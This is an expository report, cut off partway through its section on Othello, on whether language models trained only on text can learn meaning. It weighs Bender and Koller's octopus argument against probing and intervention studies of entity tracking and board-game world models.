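# World-State Representations in Text-Trained Models and the Claim That Form Alone Cannot Yield Meaning

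## The claim that meaning cannot be learned from form

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Since about 2020, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether such a model learns what any of the words mean. Some hold that text alone cannot supply meaning. Others point to experiments in which researchers used a model's internal states to work out the situation behind a text or game, such as what a box contains at a given moment in a story or which discs lie on a board. Whether these findings answer the claim depends largely on exactly what was claimed.

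*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) is the best-known statement of the claim that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. This report calls it the form-only claim. NLU stands for natural language understanding. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, wrote the paper when BERT and GPT-2 were the leading models, partly to object to colleagues who described such models as "understanding" text, but their argument applies to any model trained only on form. The claim divided the field. About half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey thought a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

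### Form, meaning and intent

Form, for Bender and Koller, is any observable realisation of language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. Let E be the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, meaning whatever speakers want to achieve by speaking (pass on a fact, get a window opened, be sociable). Then meaning is a relation

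M ⊆ E × I

which contains each pair (e, i) such that people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding e is retrieving i. The intents have to be about something other than language, but it need not be anything physical. Bank accounts count, and so does a purely hypothetical world in the speaker's mind.

They add a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, the part that stays constant across every context of use. They require only that s have an interpretation, such as a way of testing its truth against a model of the world, and otherwise take no position on what conventional meanings are.

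Communication uses both relations. A speaker chooses an expression whose conventional meaning suits their intent. The listener recovers that meaning, then infers the intent from the situation and from guesses about the speaker. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener can tell from the conventional meaning only that the request refers to a French emperor. They work out that they should put a hand inside their coat by thinking about what the photographer wants.

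Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, so its training data contain expressions but no intents or conventional meanings. M pairs expressions with intents, and C pairs them with conventional meanings. They argue that a model cannot learn either pairing from the expressions alone, and that more text doesn't help because it only adds more expressions. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had made a similar point in 1990 about a person who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary and can only go from one unknown word to the next.

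Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on English text and, separately, on a very large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. The model is then shown a picture and asked how many of the dogs in it are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that this test is ridiculous, as is a parallel one about running Java programs, but their point is that it is impossible because of what was missing from the training data.

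The step from "the data contain no intents" to "the data contain too little information about intents to learn from" needs scrutiny. The people who wrote the text had intents about a world. Bender and Koller grant this, describing the exchanged messages as a projection of the speakers' intents into linguistic form, and whatever a learner picks up as a reflection of those intents. A projection loses information but rarely all of it, so the question is how much a good enough learner could recover. Bender and Koller's answer, that reconstruction from form alone is hopeless, is based largely on a thought experiment.

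### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot visit or observe the islands, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. He then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

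The octopus handles small talk well. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed building instructions and asks how it went. The octopus replies with something B used to say in response to similar-looking messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because A is the one making sense of it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and needs to know how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus can't offer any useful help, and if A survived long enough, A would realize that the replies weren't coming from B.

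The octopus is supposed to lack two separate things. He has never come across a coconut or a rope, so he could not pick out the one that "coconut" names if somebody laid the objects in front of him. He also has no way to form and test guesses about what A is trying to communicate.

The octopus story also includes a forecast that a system trained only on form will eventually give itself away, and this forecast has held up poorly. When Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Three years later, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observed in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that current models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. In their retelling, the castaways might never notice the switch, but it remains unclear whether the octopus's messages mean anything apart from what the humans read into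 them. Good answers therefore count against the forecast but don't refute the claim that meaning cannot, in principle, be learned from form alone. They do weaken the argument, because Bender and Koller had offered failure on a sensitive enough test as the visible symptom of missing meaning. Without that symptom, anyone who wants to know whether meaning is missing has to examine the model's internal workings.

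### Three things the claim could deny

"Cannot learn meaning" could rule out at least three different things.

On the *information reading*, a text-only system acquires only facts about form and no semantic information. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes the octopus story to imply that such a model could at most represent formal properties of language. Some of Bender and Koller's wording suggests this reading, but they would probably not accept the strict version. They concede that BERT has likely learned something about meaning, in the way that syntax captures something about meaning, but call this an incomplete reflection of actual meaning.

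On the *reference reading*, a model trained only on form has no link to things in the world. This reading fits the complaint that the octopus doesn't know what "rope" refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the missing link referential grounding, which is whatever connects a representation to an entity or a property. They distinguish it from relational grounding, in which a word gets part of its meaning from its relations to other words, as "bachelor" does from "unmarried" and "male". Text is full of such relations, but a critic can grant that a model learns all of them and still deny that its words refer to anything.

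On the *intent reading*, a model trained only on form cannot gain any grasp of what speakers are trying to convey. This reading is closest to the official definition, since M pairs expressions with intents. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) analyzes this version in probabilistic terms, examining what any system could infer about intended meanings from the distribution of language use, however much text it observes.

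Suppose researchers feed a model the sentence "Ann put the key in the box, then moved it to the drawer", and find an internal state that marks the key as in the drawer and no longer in the box. This would refute the strict information reading, because the state is about the situation and changes with it.

The finding about the drawer would not settle reference. A state that amounts to "item one is now at place two" would fit a ship and two harbours equally well, so its structure alone doesn't make it about a key. One possible reply is that the relations in a whole language are far richer than those in one sentence, and so fit far fewer candidates. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* notes that some authors appeal to structural correspondences (mappings under which relations among internal states mirror relations among things)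 because they seem to offer an answer to the octopus thought experiment. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) is more guarded. It holds that if models are linked to the world at all, it is because human acts of referring left relational traces in language, and training turned those traces into stable numerical relations. Either way, an argument is still needed to get from the relations to the things, and the finding about the drawer doesn't supply one.

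Grasping a speaker's intent requires more than tracking the state of the world. "The key is in the drawer" can be an offer, a reproach or a lie, and a system could track the key's location perfectly without being able to tell which one the speaker meant. Bender and Koller warn against confusing communicative intent with the truth about the world, since speakers can be mistaken or insincere.

A finding like the one about the drawer challenges their argument most on conventional meaning. They say a network's internal representations don't qualify as conventional meanings because they lack interpretations. But a state that somebody can check against the described situation looks like at least part of an interpretation. They could answer that a described situation isn't yet something outside language, though that is harder to defend when they already count hypothetical worlds as outside language.

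### How researchers look inside a model

The basic training task is *next-token prediction*. A token is a word or a piece of one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 splitting "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Training starts with random parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, so the first guesses are no better than chance. After each guess, the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. It repeats this over billions of steps, and nobody gives the model the rule that English verbs agree with their subjects.

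*Activations* are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to prediction. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, then revises the lists layer by layer, mixing in information from other tokens. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed after training, activations are computed anew for each input. If a network reliably gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", its activations should contain some trace of the plural subject.

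Researchers look for the trace with a *probe*, a small classifier. They run the model on many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, record the activations, and train the probe to tell singular from plural using only those activations. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a powerful enough probe may compute the property itself instead of finding it in the model, and that a model may carry information it never uses.

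An *intervention* tests whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected. According to work reviewed in Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), erasing information about grammatical number makes a model worse at choosing between "is" and "are". This is good evidence that the model relied on that information, which the probe alone could not show.

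### Why the test became world states

None of this contradicts Bender and Koller's claim, because grammatical number is a matter of form. They themselves cite studies in which language models learn subject–verb agreement. A finding bears on their claim only if it concerns something outside the text.

The passage "Ann puts the key in an empty box. She carries the box to the kitchen and takes the key out. Ben opens the box and finds" is likely to continue with "nothing". A sensible continuation depends on the key having travelled to the kitchen and the box being empty again, though neither is stated. A predictor that relies on which words occur together will favor "key", since "key" and "box" appear together throughout. One that tracks the box's contents will do better. Those contents are part of the *world state*, which is how things stand at a given point in the situation behind the sequence.

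Training on prediction pushes a model somewhat toward keeping track of world states, but shortcuts may also let it predict well. Bender and Koller mention a test of argument comprehension on which BERT did surprisingly well, until other researchers added examples that negated one piece of the original and BERT's score fell to chance. Success at continuing stories is therefore not enough to show that a model tracks world states.

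World states are also convenient for probing. Anyone who writes the story or knows the rules of the game knows the correct state at each step, and can check a probe's output against it. Correct answers would be much harder to define for a concept like "justice". In van Duijn and colleagues' survey, the evidence from probes and interventions on plain language models is strongest for world models, though only in narrow domains such as board games.

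The discussion that follows is limited in scope, because many leading models now train on images as well as text. Chat models usually go through a further stage in which people rank replies, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the main model to score well on those predictions. Some models also act, for instance by running code and receiving error messages. Van Duijn and colleagues think that this weakens the premise of the octopus story, but they add that such feedback mostly arrives as more text and changes the model's parameters only if developers train on it afterwards.

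Bender and Koller's claim that meaning cannot be learned from form applies to language models, which they define as systems trained only to predict strings. They allow that form together with other data could teach meaning, to the extent that the other data reflect what speakers intend. A chatbot's clever reply is therefore evidence against their claim only if the ability to produce it came from text. Clearer evidence comes from models trained only on text or lists of game moves, and from larger models at the text-only stage of training, before anyone ranks their replies.

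## The case from text: models that track described objects

On the most favourable view, text-trained models learn the situations text describes, because those situations determine what can sensibly come next. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, gave this view its first detailed experimental support and offered their study as an empirical response to Bender and Koller. Their main example is a passage from a text adventure in which you pick up an old key, the only item in a chest. In the next sentence you could unlock a door, but you couldn't take an apple out of the chest. A reader has to infer that the chest is now empty, because the passage never mentions it.

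Li and colleagues used probes to look for internal states that represent facts, such as whether a chest is empty, then changed some of those states to see whether the model's output changed to match.

### Meaning as a set of possible situations

To check activations for meaning, Li and colleagues needed an exact account of what a passage means. They took it from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics in which the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to what a listener knows.

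In this framework, a *situation* is an assignment of true or false to every proposition of the form P(x) or R(x, y), such as eaten(apple) or contains(chest, key). For example, the chest might contain the key and somebody might have eaten the apple, while in another situation the apple is in the chest, uneaten. An *information state* is the set of situations consistent with the text so far.

Before the story starts, every consistent situation is possible. The sentence "The only thing in the chest is an old key" rules out those in which the chest is empty or contains an apple. In every situation that remains, contains(chest, key) is true and contains(chest, apple) is false, even though the sentence doesn't mention apples. eaten(apple) is true in some of the remaining situations and false in others, so its value is unknown. An information state I therefore gives each proposition φ one of three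 values, I(φ) ∈ {T, F, ?}. When you pick up the key, contains(chest, key) switches to false and empty(chest) to true.

This is a fair standard to use against Bender and Koller because an information state has the kind of interpretation they require of a conventional meaning, although it leaves out what the speaker is trying to achieve.

### Reading beakers and chests from activations

Li and colleagues studied two models, BART (about 139 million parameters) and T5 (about 220 million), both tiny by current standards. Each has an encoder, which turns a passage into activations, and a decoder, which uses those activations to produce the output. The encoder reads in both directions, so its activations for an early phrase can reflect a later one. Both models had already been trained on general text, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned them (trained them further) on text from one of two small domains.

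The first domain, Alchemy, involves seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each passage first describes every beaker in a fixed format ("the first beaker has 1 green, the second beaker has 2 red"), then gives human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing. The model learns to predict the next instruction. The opening description and the instructions fully determine what each beaker contains.

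The second domain, TextWorld, generates text adventures. The model learns to continue transcripts of a player's actions and the game's responses. Some facts remain unknown because the player hasn't explored everything. To identify these, Li and colleagues trained a second BART model to predict the facts from transcripts, and labelled a fact unknown when that model wasn't confident. "Unknown" in TextWorld therefore means roughly "hard for a trained network to predict", which is looser than the definition in dynamic semantics.

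The probe has three parts. Writing E(x) for the encoder's activations on passage x, it succeeds on a proposition φ when

cls(embed(φ), loc(φ, E(x))) = I(φ)

The *proposition embedder*, embed, turns φ into an English sentence such as "the first beaker has 2 green", runs it through the same encoder and averages the activations into a single list of numbers. The *localizer*, loc, selects which part of the passage to take activations from. For Alchemy it averages the activations over the opening description of the beaker in question, even if later instructions have made that description out of date. The *classifier*, cls, compares the two lists and gives a truth value. It is linear, so it can only weight and add numbers. Li and colleagues argue that this makes it too weak to work out the state from the words by itself. In Alchemy the classifier picks the proposition about the beaker that matches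 best. In TextWorld it scores true, false and unknown separately.

The beakers' states are much easier to find through the model's own encoding of sentences about them. When Li and colleagues replaced the English sentences with a hand-made numerical code for beakers and colours, accuracy on individual beakers fell from 75.0% to 45.7% for BART.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the probe got every proposition right about one beaker or entity (in TextWorld, sometimes a pair of entities) or about the whole state.

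| What the probe or guess relied on | Alchemy, whole state | Alchemy, one beaker | TextWorld, whole state | TextWorld, one entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with pretraining and fine-tuning | 14.3 | 75.5 | 53.8 | 96.9 |
| T5 with pretraining only | 4.3 | 74.1 | 38.9 | 94.3 |
| Network with fine-tuning only | 1.5 | 62.8 | 14.4 | 81.2 |
| Network with random parameters | 0.4 | 64.9 | 11.3 | 74.5 |
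| No change: everything stays as first described | 0.0 | 62.7 | 9.7 | 74.1 |
| No language model: each entity's most frequent final state | 0.0 | 32.4 | 1.8 | 81.8 |

T5 beats every baseline by a wide margin on whole states. On single beakers it is right 75.5% of the time, but assuming that nothing ever changes would be right 62.7% of the time, because one instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers.

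An Alchemy state counts as correct only if all seven beakers are correct. If errors on different beakers were independent, T5's accuracy of 75.5% per beaker would give 0.755⁷ ≈ 14.0% of states fully correct, close to the 14.3% that Li and colleagues measured. The match is partly luck, because the same calculation for BART, at 75.0% per beaker, gives 13.3%, while the measured figure is 7.6%. BART's errors must be spread over more states than they would be if they were independent, which leaves fewer states with no errors.

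The row for pretraining without fine-tuning matters for the argument about text. T5 had never trained on Alchemy in that condition, yet the probe still got 74.1% of beakers right. A network with fine-tuning but no pretraining did no better than the no-change guess. Much of what the probe reads therefore seems to come from general text, though fine-tuning helps considerably with whole states. (TextWorld transcripts themselves include descriptions of rooms and objects, and whether such text counts as form alone is a separate dispute.)

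### Making a model act as if two beakers were empty

To test whether the models use these states, Li and colleagues ran an intervention. They took two passages with the same opening description, followed by an instruction to drain the first beaker in passage 1 and the second beaker in passage 2. They ran the encoder on both passages, then replaced passage 1's activations over the opening description of the second beaker with the corresponding activations from passage 2.

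No actual passage produced this mixture of activations. It doesn't include the instruction to drain the second beaker, so only the activations for that beaker's description can contain information about the instruction. If those activations encode the beaker's state, the decoder should now generate instructions consistent with both beakers being empty, and avoid instructions to drain, pour or mix either one.

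With T5, 75.4% of the continuations from the mixture were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% from the unmixed activations for passage 1 and 29.1% for passage 2. The unmixed rates are above zero because some instructions leave both beakers alone by chance. For BART, the figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%. The state of a particular beaker is therefore represented in a specific part of the activations, and changing that part changes what the model writes.

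Li and colleagues describe the states they found as structured, queryable and manipulable, as world models in formal semantics should be. They conclude that, in this "narrow sense", training on text produces "not just models of linguistic form, but models of meaning". The narrow sense concerns information states in very simple domains. If the result holds, it refutes the strict information reading of the form-only claim but does not settle whether text alone can yield reference.

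Li and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their results. The main probe of T5 recovered the complete state only 53.8% of the time, in a task that most people would find very simple. The intervention does not show whether errors in a model's text come from errors in its internal states. The worlds also contain only a handful of objects, and Li and colleagues contrast them with Bender and Koller's coconut catapult, which requires a much richer understanding of how objects interact.

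### How much of the result was tracking

Two years later, in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) reexamined the Alchemy results and found a more basic problem. In 62.7% of the cases, the beaker's contents hadn't changed. In another 24.9%, the beaker started with liquid and ended up empty, so an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker" gives away the answer, whatever the beaker held before. They call both kinds of case trivial. Only the remaining 12.4% require a model to combine the starting contents with what happened next. The probe got 86.8% of the trivial cases right and 3.1% of the others.

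The original study's error analysis for BART suggests the same conclusion. When the probe was wrong about a beaker, it gave the beaker's starting contents 36.8% of the time and "empty" the other 63.2%. A probe that chose only between those two answers would make the same mistakes.

Li and colleagues also trained a full BART decoder, in place of the linear probe, to write out the final state. It got 53.5% of whole Alchemy states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe and 0% for the random baseline. The encoder may therefore hold more information about the beakers than a linear probe can read. But the decoder is itself a powerful network and may have done some of the tracking.

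The intervention is also limited to emptying beakers, so it shows that BART and T5 use the fact that a beaker is empty. They could do this without being able to work out the result of pouring two units of red into a beaker that already held one of green.

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022), in *Baked-in State Probing*, tested more directly whether a model uses its state representations. They gave BART, fine-tuned on Alchemy as in the original study, 100 passages, each with a list of candidate next instructions, some of which were impossible given the contents of the beakers. BART's top choice was possible 48% of the time, compared with about 46% for random choice. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' intervention, in which 93% of T5's continuations were consistent with a beaker having just been emptied. But that experiment used template-generated instructions and checked only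 the emptied beakers, while Toshniwal and colleagues' test covered every way in which an instruction could be impossible.

They also trained versions of BART on text that included descriptions of the current state. These versions chose a possible instruction 70% to 74% of the time, and the best of them got 57.8% of whole states right. BART could evidently learn to track beakers and use that information, but fine-tuning on the instructions alone hadn't taught it to.

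### Boxes and code

Kim and Schuster designed their test so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the opening description or by spotting a single telling word. The test describes seven boxes and their contents, then lists up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains", and its answer is correct only if it lists everything in the box and nothing else. The objects are everyday items that could go in any box, so knowing what usually goes where doesn't help, and no operation empties a box without naming what was in it. In some versions, the examples in the prompt share almost no vocabulary with the test, because real tracking shouldn't depend on the wording.

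Kim and Schuster tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Only the GPT-3.5 models, the ones trained on large amounts of computer code, could track a box's contents when they had changed. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained mostly on text, failed. They concluded that "pretraining on text corpora alone does not make this capacity surface", although an ordinary T5 could learn the task to some extent if trained on examples.

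OpenAI had published little about how GPT-3.5 was trained, so code was only a guess at the cause. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested this guess by comparing open models with versions of the same models further trained on code. The code training clearly helped Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and DeepSeek at 7 billion, but helped the smallest Llama 2 and Gemma only slightly. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent gain. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also trained to follow instructions, was right in 64.9% of the cases with at least one relevant operation. An older 7-billion-parameter Llama was right in 97.9% of cases when nothing had happened to the box but only 4.3% when something had, so it was mostly copying the initial description.

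One plausible explanation is that writing correct code requires keeping track of the values of variables, and ordinary prose rarely requires such strict tracking. If so, the result complicates the optimistic view. Code is text, but it also has exact consequences when a computer runs it, so a model trained on large amounts of code may not have learned from form alone.

More recent work suggests that the boxes task made code look more important than it is. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, point out that people would also struggle with the boxes without pen and paper. They wrote templates for short, readable stories in which somebody tidies a room and moves a key or a postcard between a drawer, a bag and a basket. They then compared the probabilities a model gave to two continuations, only one of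 which has the character taking the object from where it is, so chance accuracy is 50%. Accuracy in the Pythia family of open models rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and the 410-million-parameter model already matched the average human participant. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both released in 2024 with about 70 billion parameters each, made almost no errors.

Two further results support the case from text. When Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words or with absurd objects, such as a volcano in a drawer, accuracy stayed within three percentage points, so the models weren't relying on which objects usually go where. Training to follow instructions improved the models' answers to direct questions but not their choice between continuations, which means the ability was already there after training on text. However, the training text of every open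 model whose scaling they traced included some code, so they can't determine whether prose alone would have been enough.

The stories may also be easier than they look. In the printed examples, the right answer is always the last container named in the last sentence that mentions the object. This rule works equally well for a key and a volcano, so a model using it could also pass the control for odd objects. Listing the contents of a box is harder, because the answer can depend on several sentences, some of which describe objects being removed. Still, when a story names every object that moves, looking up where an object was last put is a sound way to locate it. The difference between this and keeping an up-to-date picture of the room lies in the model's internal procedure, which researchers have studied separately.

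### How the models keep track

To track described objects, a model must represent which attributes belong to which object. If Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, its activations must record who lives where as well as the two people and two cities. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models mark each entity and its attribute with a matching signal in their activations, called a *binding ID*. Alice and Paris share one ID, and Bob and Rome share another. When asked where Alice lives, the model finds the attribute with the same ID as Alice.

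Feng and Steinhardt tested for binding IDs by moving activations around. If the activations for a city contain both the city and its ID, then replacing Paris's activations with those of a city that held the same place in another passage should make the model say that Alice is in the new city. It did, and they call this property factorizability. The IDs also kept working when the activations changed position. However, in at least one question-answering task the model used a different method, so models don't always use binding IDs.

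If an entity and its attribute carry matching signals, researchers can use those signals to read out whole facts. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did this with *propositional probes*, which identify entities and attributes in the activations and form propositions such as lives-in(Alice, Paris) from those the model has bound together. The output has the same form as the propositions in an information state, but binding alone covers only facts that the text states and does not later revise.

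According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, models use order and two other methods to track which items are paired. Researchers had previously thought the signal mainly recorded order, with the first person paired with the first city. The paper finds that order works well for pairs near the beginning or end of a passage but becomes unreliable in the middle, where the models depend more on the other two methods. One uses the content of the paired word, and the other points directly at the answer.

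In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) isolated the problem of tracking facts that change. They trained and fine-tuned models to predict where each of a set of objects ends up after a series of rearrangements, like following cups in a shell game. A transformer, the type of network behind all these models, has a fixed number of layers, so it would run out of them on a long series if it used the obvious method of updating the positions after each move.

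The networks learned quicker methods, which reach the final state without computing every state in between. Two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single rearrangement, whatever the starting positions, so a network can combine moves three and four before it has computed the result of moves one and two. Combining adjacent moves, then adjacent results, reduces eight moves to one in three rounds. Some networks learned this method, which Li, Guo and Andreas call the associative algorithm. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then used the associative algorithm to choose among the rest.

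Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied how larger models handle the boxes task in English. They trained two kinds of probe on the activations of Code Llama 13B at the last word before the answer. A *global* probe predicts which box any given object is in, while a *local* probe predicts only whether the object is in the box that the question is about. If the model had been updating a representation of all the boxes, both should work. The local probes reached nearly 90% accuracy on objects that the passage mentioned, where chance is about 50%. The global probes stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. The model appears to wait until the relevant box is identified and then gather the facts about it from across the passage all at once, rather than work through the operations one at a time in successive layers.

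Tang and colleagues also worked out how Code Llama handles removal. Given "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model attaches a tag to "jar" that makes it less likely to name the jar later. When they erased the tag, the model listed the jar again. The tag applies to the object regardless of which box it was in. This causes no errors in the original boxes task, because each object appears only once, so a jar removed from Box 2 is not in any other box.

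This predicted mistakes that the original test couldn't have caught. If the hat is in Box 3, an instruction to remove the hat from Box 0 should change nothing. Code Llama 13B wrongly dropped the hat from Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49%. When two boxes each held a pill and an instruction removed one, the models also dropped the other in 56% and 27% of cases, respectively. When an instruction put a removed object back, Code Llama still left it out 62% of the time, and Llama 3.1 only 1%. Erasing the tag fixed most of the failures with hats and pills, but fewer of those with returned objects, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

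Dynamic semantics describes a listener who has an information state after every sentence and updates it with the next one. The models that Tang and colleagues examined can often answer a question about a box correctly without such updates. *Queryable*, one of the three words that Li and colleagues used for the states they found, still fits these models, but they don't seem to update a state sentence by sentence, at least when the passage names every object that moves. Tang and colleagues suspect that a model has little need to keep a running total in that case. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) addresses the same question for swaps. It contrasts a model that re-encodes the whole situation immediately after each swap with one that doesn't, and the circuit in its title pairs objects with their new places when the model retrieves an answer.

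## The case from board games: Othello and chess

Ordinary text often describes where things are, so a model that tracks the location of a key may partly be reusing descriptions from its training text. A board game transcript lists only the moves, without describing the resulting board. If a network trained on such transcripts encodes the position of every piece in its activations, it must have computed those positions from the moves.

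In this debate, a world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some domain and that the system's behaviour depends on. Researchers have found world models in networks trained on Othello and on chess, and the Othello result has become the best-known evidence for the optimistic view. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng calls the Othello work a compelling demonstration that language models build world models, and he has little doubt that models trained on human text build them too.

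### A board that the transcript never shows

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other, and the game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Every trapped disc then flips to the player's colour. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

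Suppose Black opens at F4, which traps the white disc on E4 and turns it black. White replies at F3, which traps the same disc along a diagonal and turns it white again. The transcript reads "F4, F3", with no record of E4, colours or flipping. Working out which moves are legal next requires the colour of E4, which can be found only by applying the rules to the whole list of moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) exploits this dependence by varying the rules for updating the board, so that the same list of moves leads to different positions.

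### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on such transcripts. (A different Li, Belinda Li, led the beaker study.) Kenneth Li's team wanted to know whether a network that predicts sequences well has only memorized correlations, and they cited Bender and Koller among those who think this kind of training is inherently limiting.

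Othello-GPT is a small 8-layer transformer. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The four centre squares have no tokens because they are occupied from the start. The network began with random parameters, and nothing in its input indicated that the tokens stood for squares, that B4 and C4 were neighbours, or that there was a board. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves.

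They then tested it on games it had not seen, checking after each move whether its top prediction for the next move was legal. The prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A version trained on games from a collection of only about 140,000 between human players made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

Memorizing whole games cannot explain these results. Black has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, yet the copy made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on sequences absent from its training data. Some of the same positions can arise from other openings, but the network receives only moves as input, so it could not have memorized the positions directly.

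To test whether the network represented the board, they trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate that never fell below 20%, compared with around 27% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which is a small neural network, had an error rate of 1.7% at the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network.

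A nonlinear probe might compute the board itself, even if the network didn't, a doubt that van Duijn and colleagues restate for this case. Comparison with an untrained network partly answers it. The untrained network's activations also preserve some information about the moves, so a probe able to work out the board from scrambled moves should have done well there too. But random scrambling may make the moves harder to use, and even an accurate probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds.

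### Changing one disc inside the network

Li and colleagues therefore edited the board in the network's activations, leaving the list of moves as it was. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Run the network on part of a game, and use the probe to read the board, B, from its activations.
2. Choose one square and change its disc, for example from white to black. Call the altered board B′, and use the rules of Othello to list the moves that would be legal on it.
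3. At the fourth layer, adjust the activations for the latest move in small steps until the probe reads B′. If x stands for the activations, each step is

   x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

   where p(x) is the probe's reading, L measures how far that reading is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. Ordinary training uses the same method, gradient descent, to change a network's parameters. Here the parameters stay fixed and only the activations change.
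4. Let the network compute its next layer. This partly undoes the edit, because the new layer also draws on the activations for earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. Repeat the adjustment at each layer up to the last.
5. If B′ has N legal moves, take the network's N most probable moves and count the errors, meaning illegal moves that it included plus legal moves that it left out.

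On 1,000 positions that could arise in a real game, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors. Its predictions from before the edit averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so each mistake counts as two errors. The edited network therefore predicted about one illegal move per 17 positions, compared with an average of about 1.3 per position for the unedited predictions.

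Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could produce. The network averaged 0.06 errors, against 2.59 without the edit. Memory of similar positions cannot easily explain this, since no such position can occur in the training games. The editing procedure used only the probe's reading of the discs, with no information about which moves the change would make legal, so the network's later layers produced the new list of moves from the changed disc.

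*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares what the probes found to a grid of two kinds of seeds, arranged to match the game you are playing. The intervention is like swapping one seed for the other kind and then hearing different moves called out.

These edits show more than the beaker experiment, which showed only that a text model could use the fact that a beaker was empty. They also suggest why Othello-GPT represents the whole board while Code Llama seems to represent a box's contents only after the question names that box. Othello-GPT has to predict the next move after every move, and any empty square might be the answer.

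### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, resolved the puzzling failure of linear probes by changing the labels. Using the same trained network, they labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, so a black disc counted as "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% for linear probes using black and white labels. It even outperformed the nonlinear probe, which reached 98.7%.

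The labels matter because a linear probe can only add signals, not multiply them. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is then black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1. If the network's activations encode m, a linear probe for black and white would have to multiply m by t. It can still find the empty squares but does little better than guess at the colours. About 53% of squares are empty, so perfect accuracy on those and random guesses on the rest would give roughly 76%, very close to what Nanda and colleagues measured.

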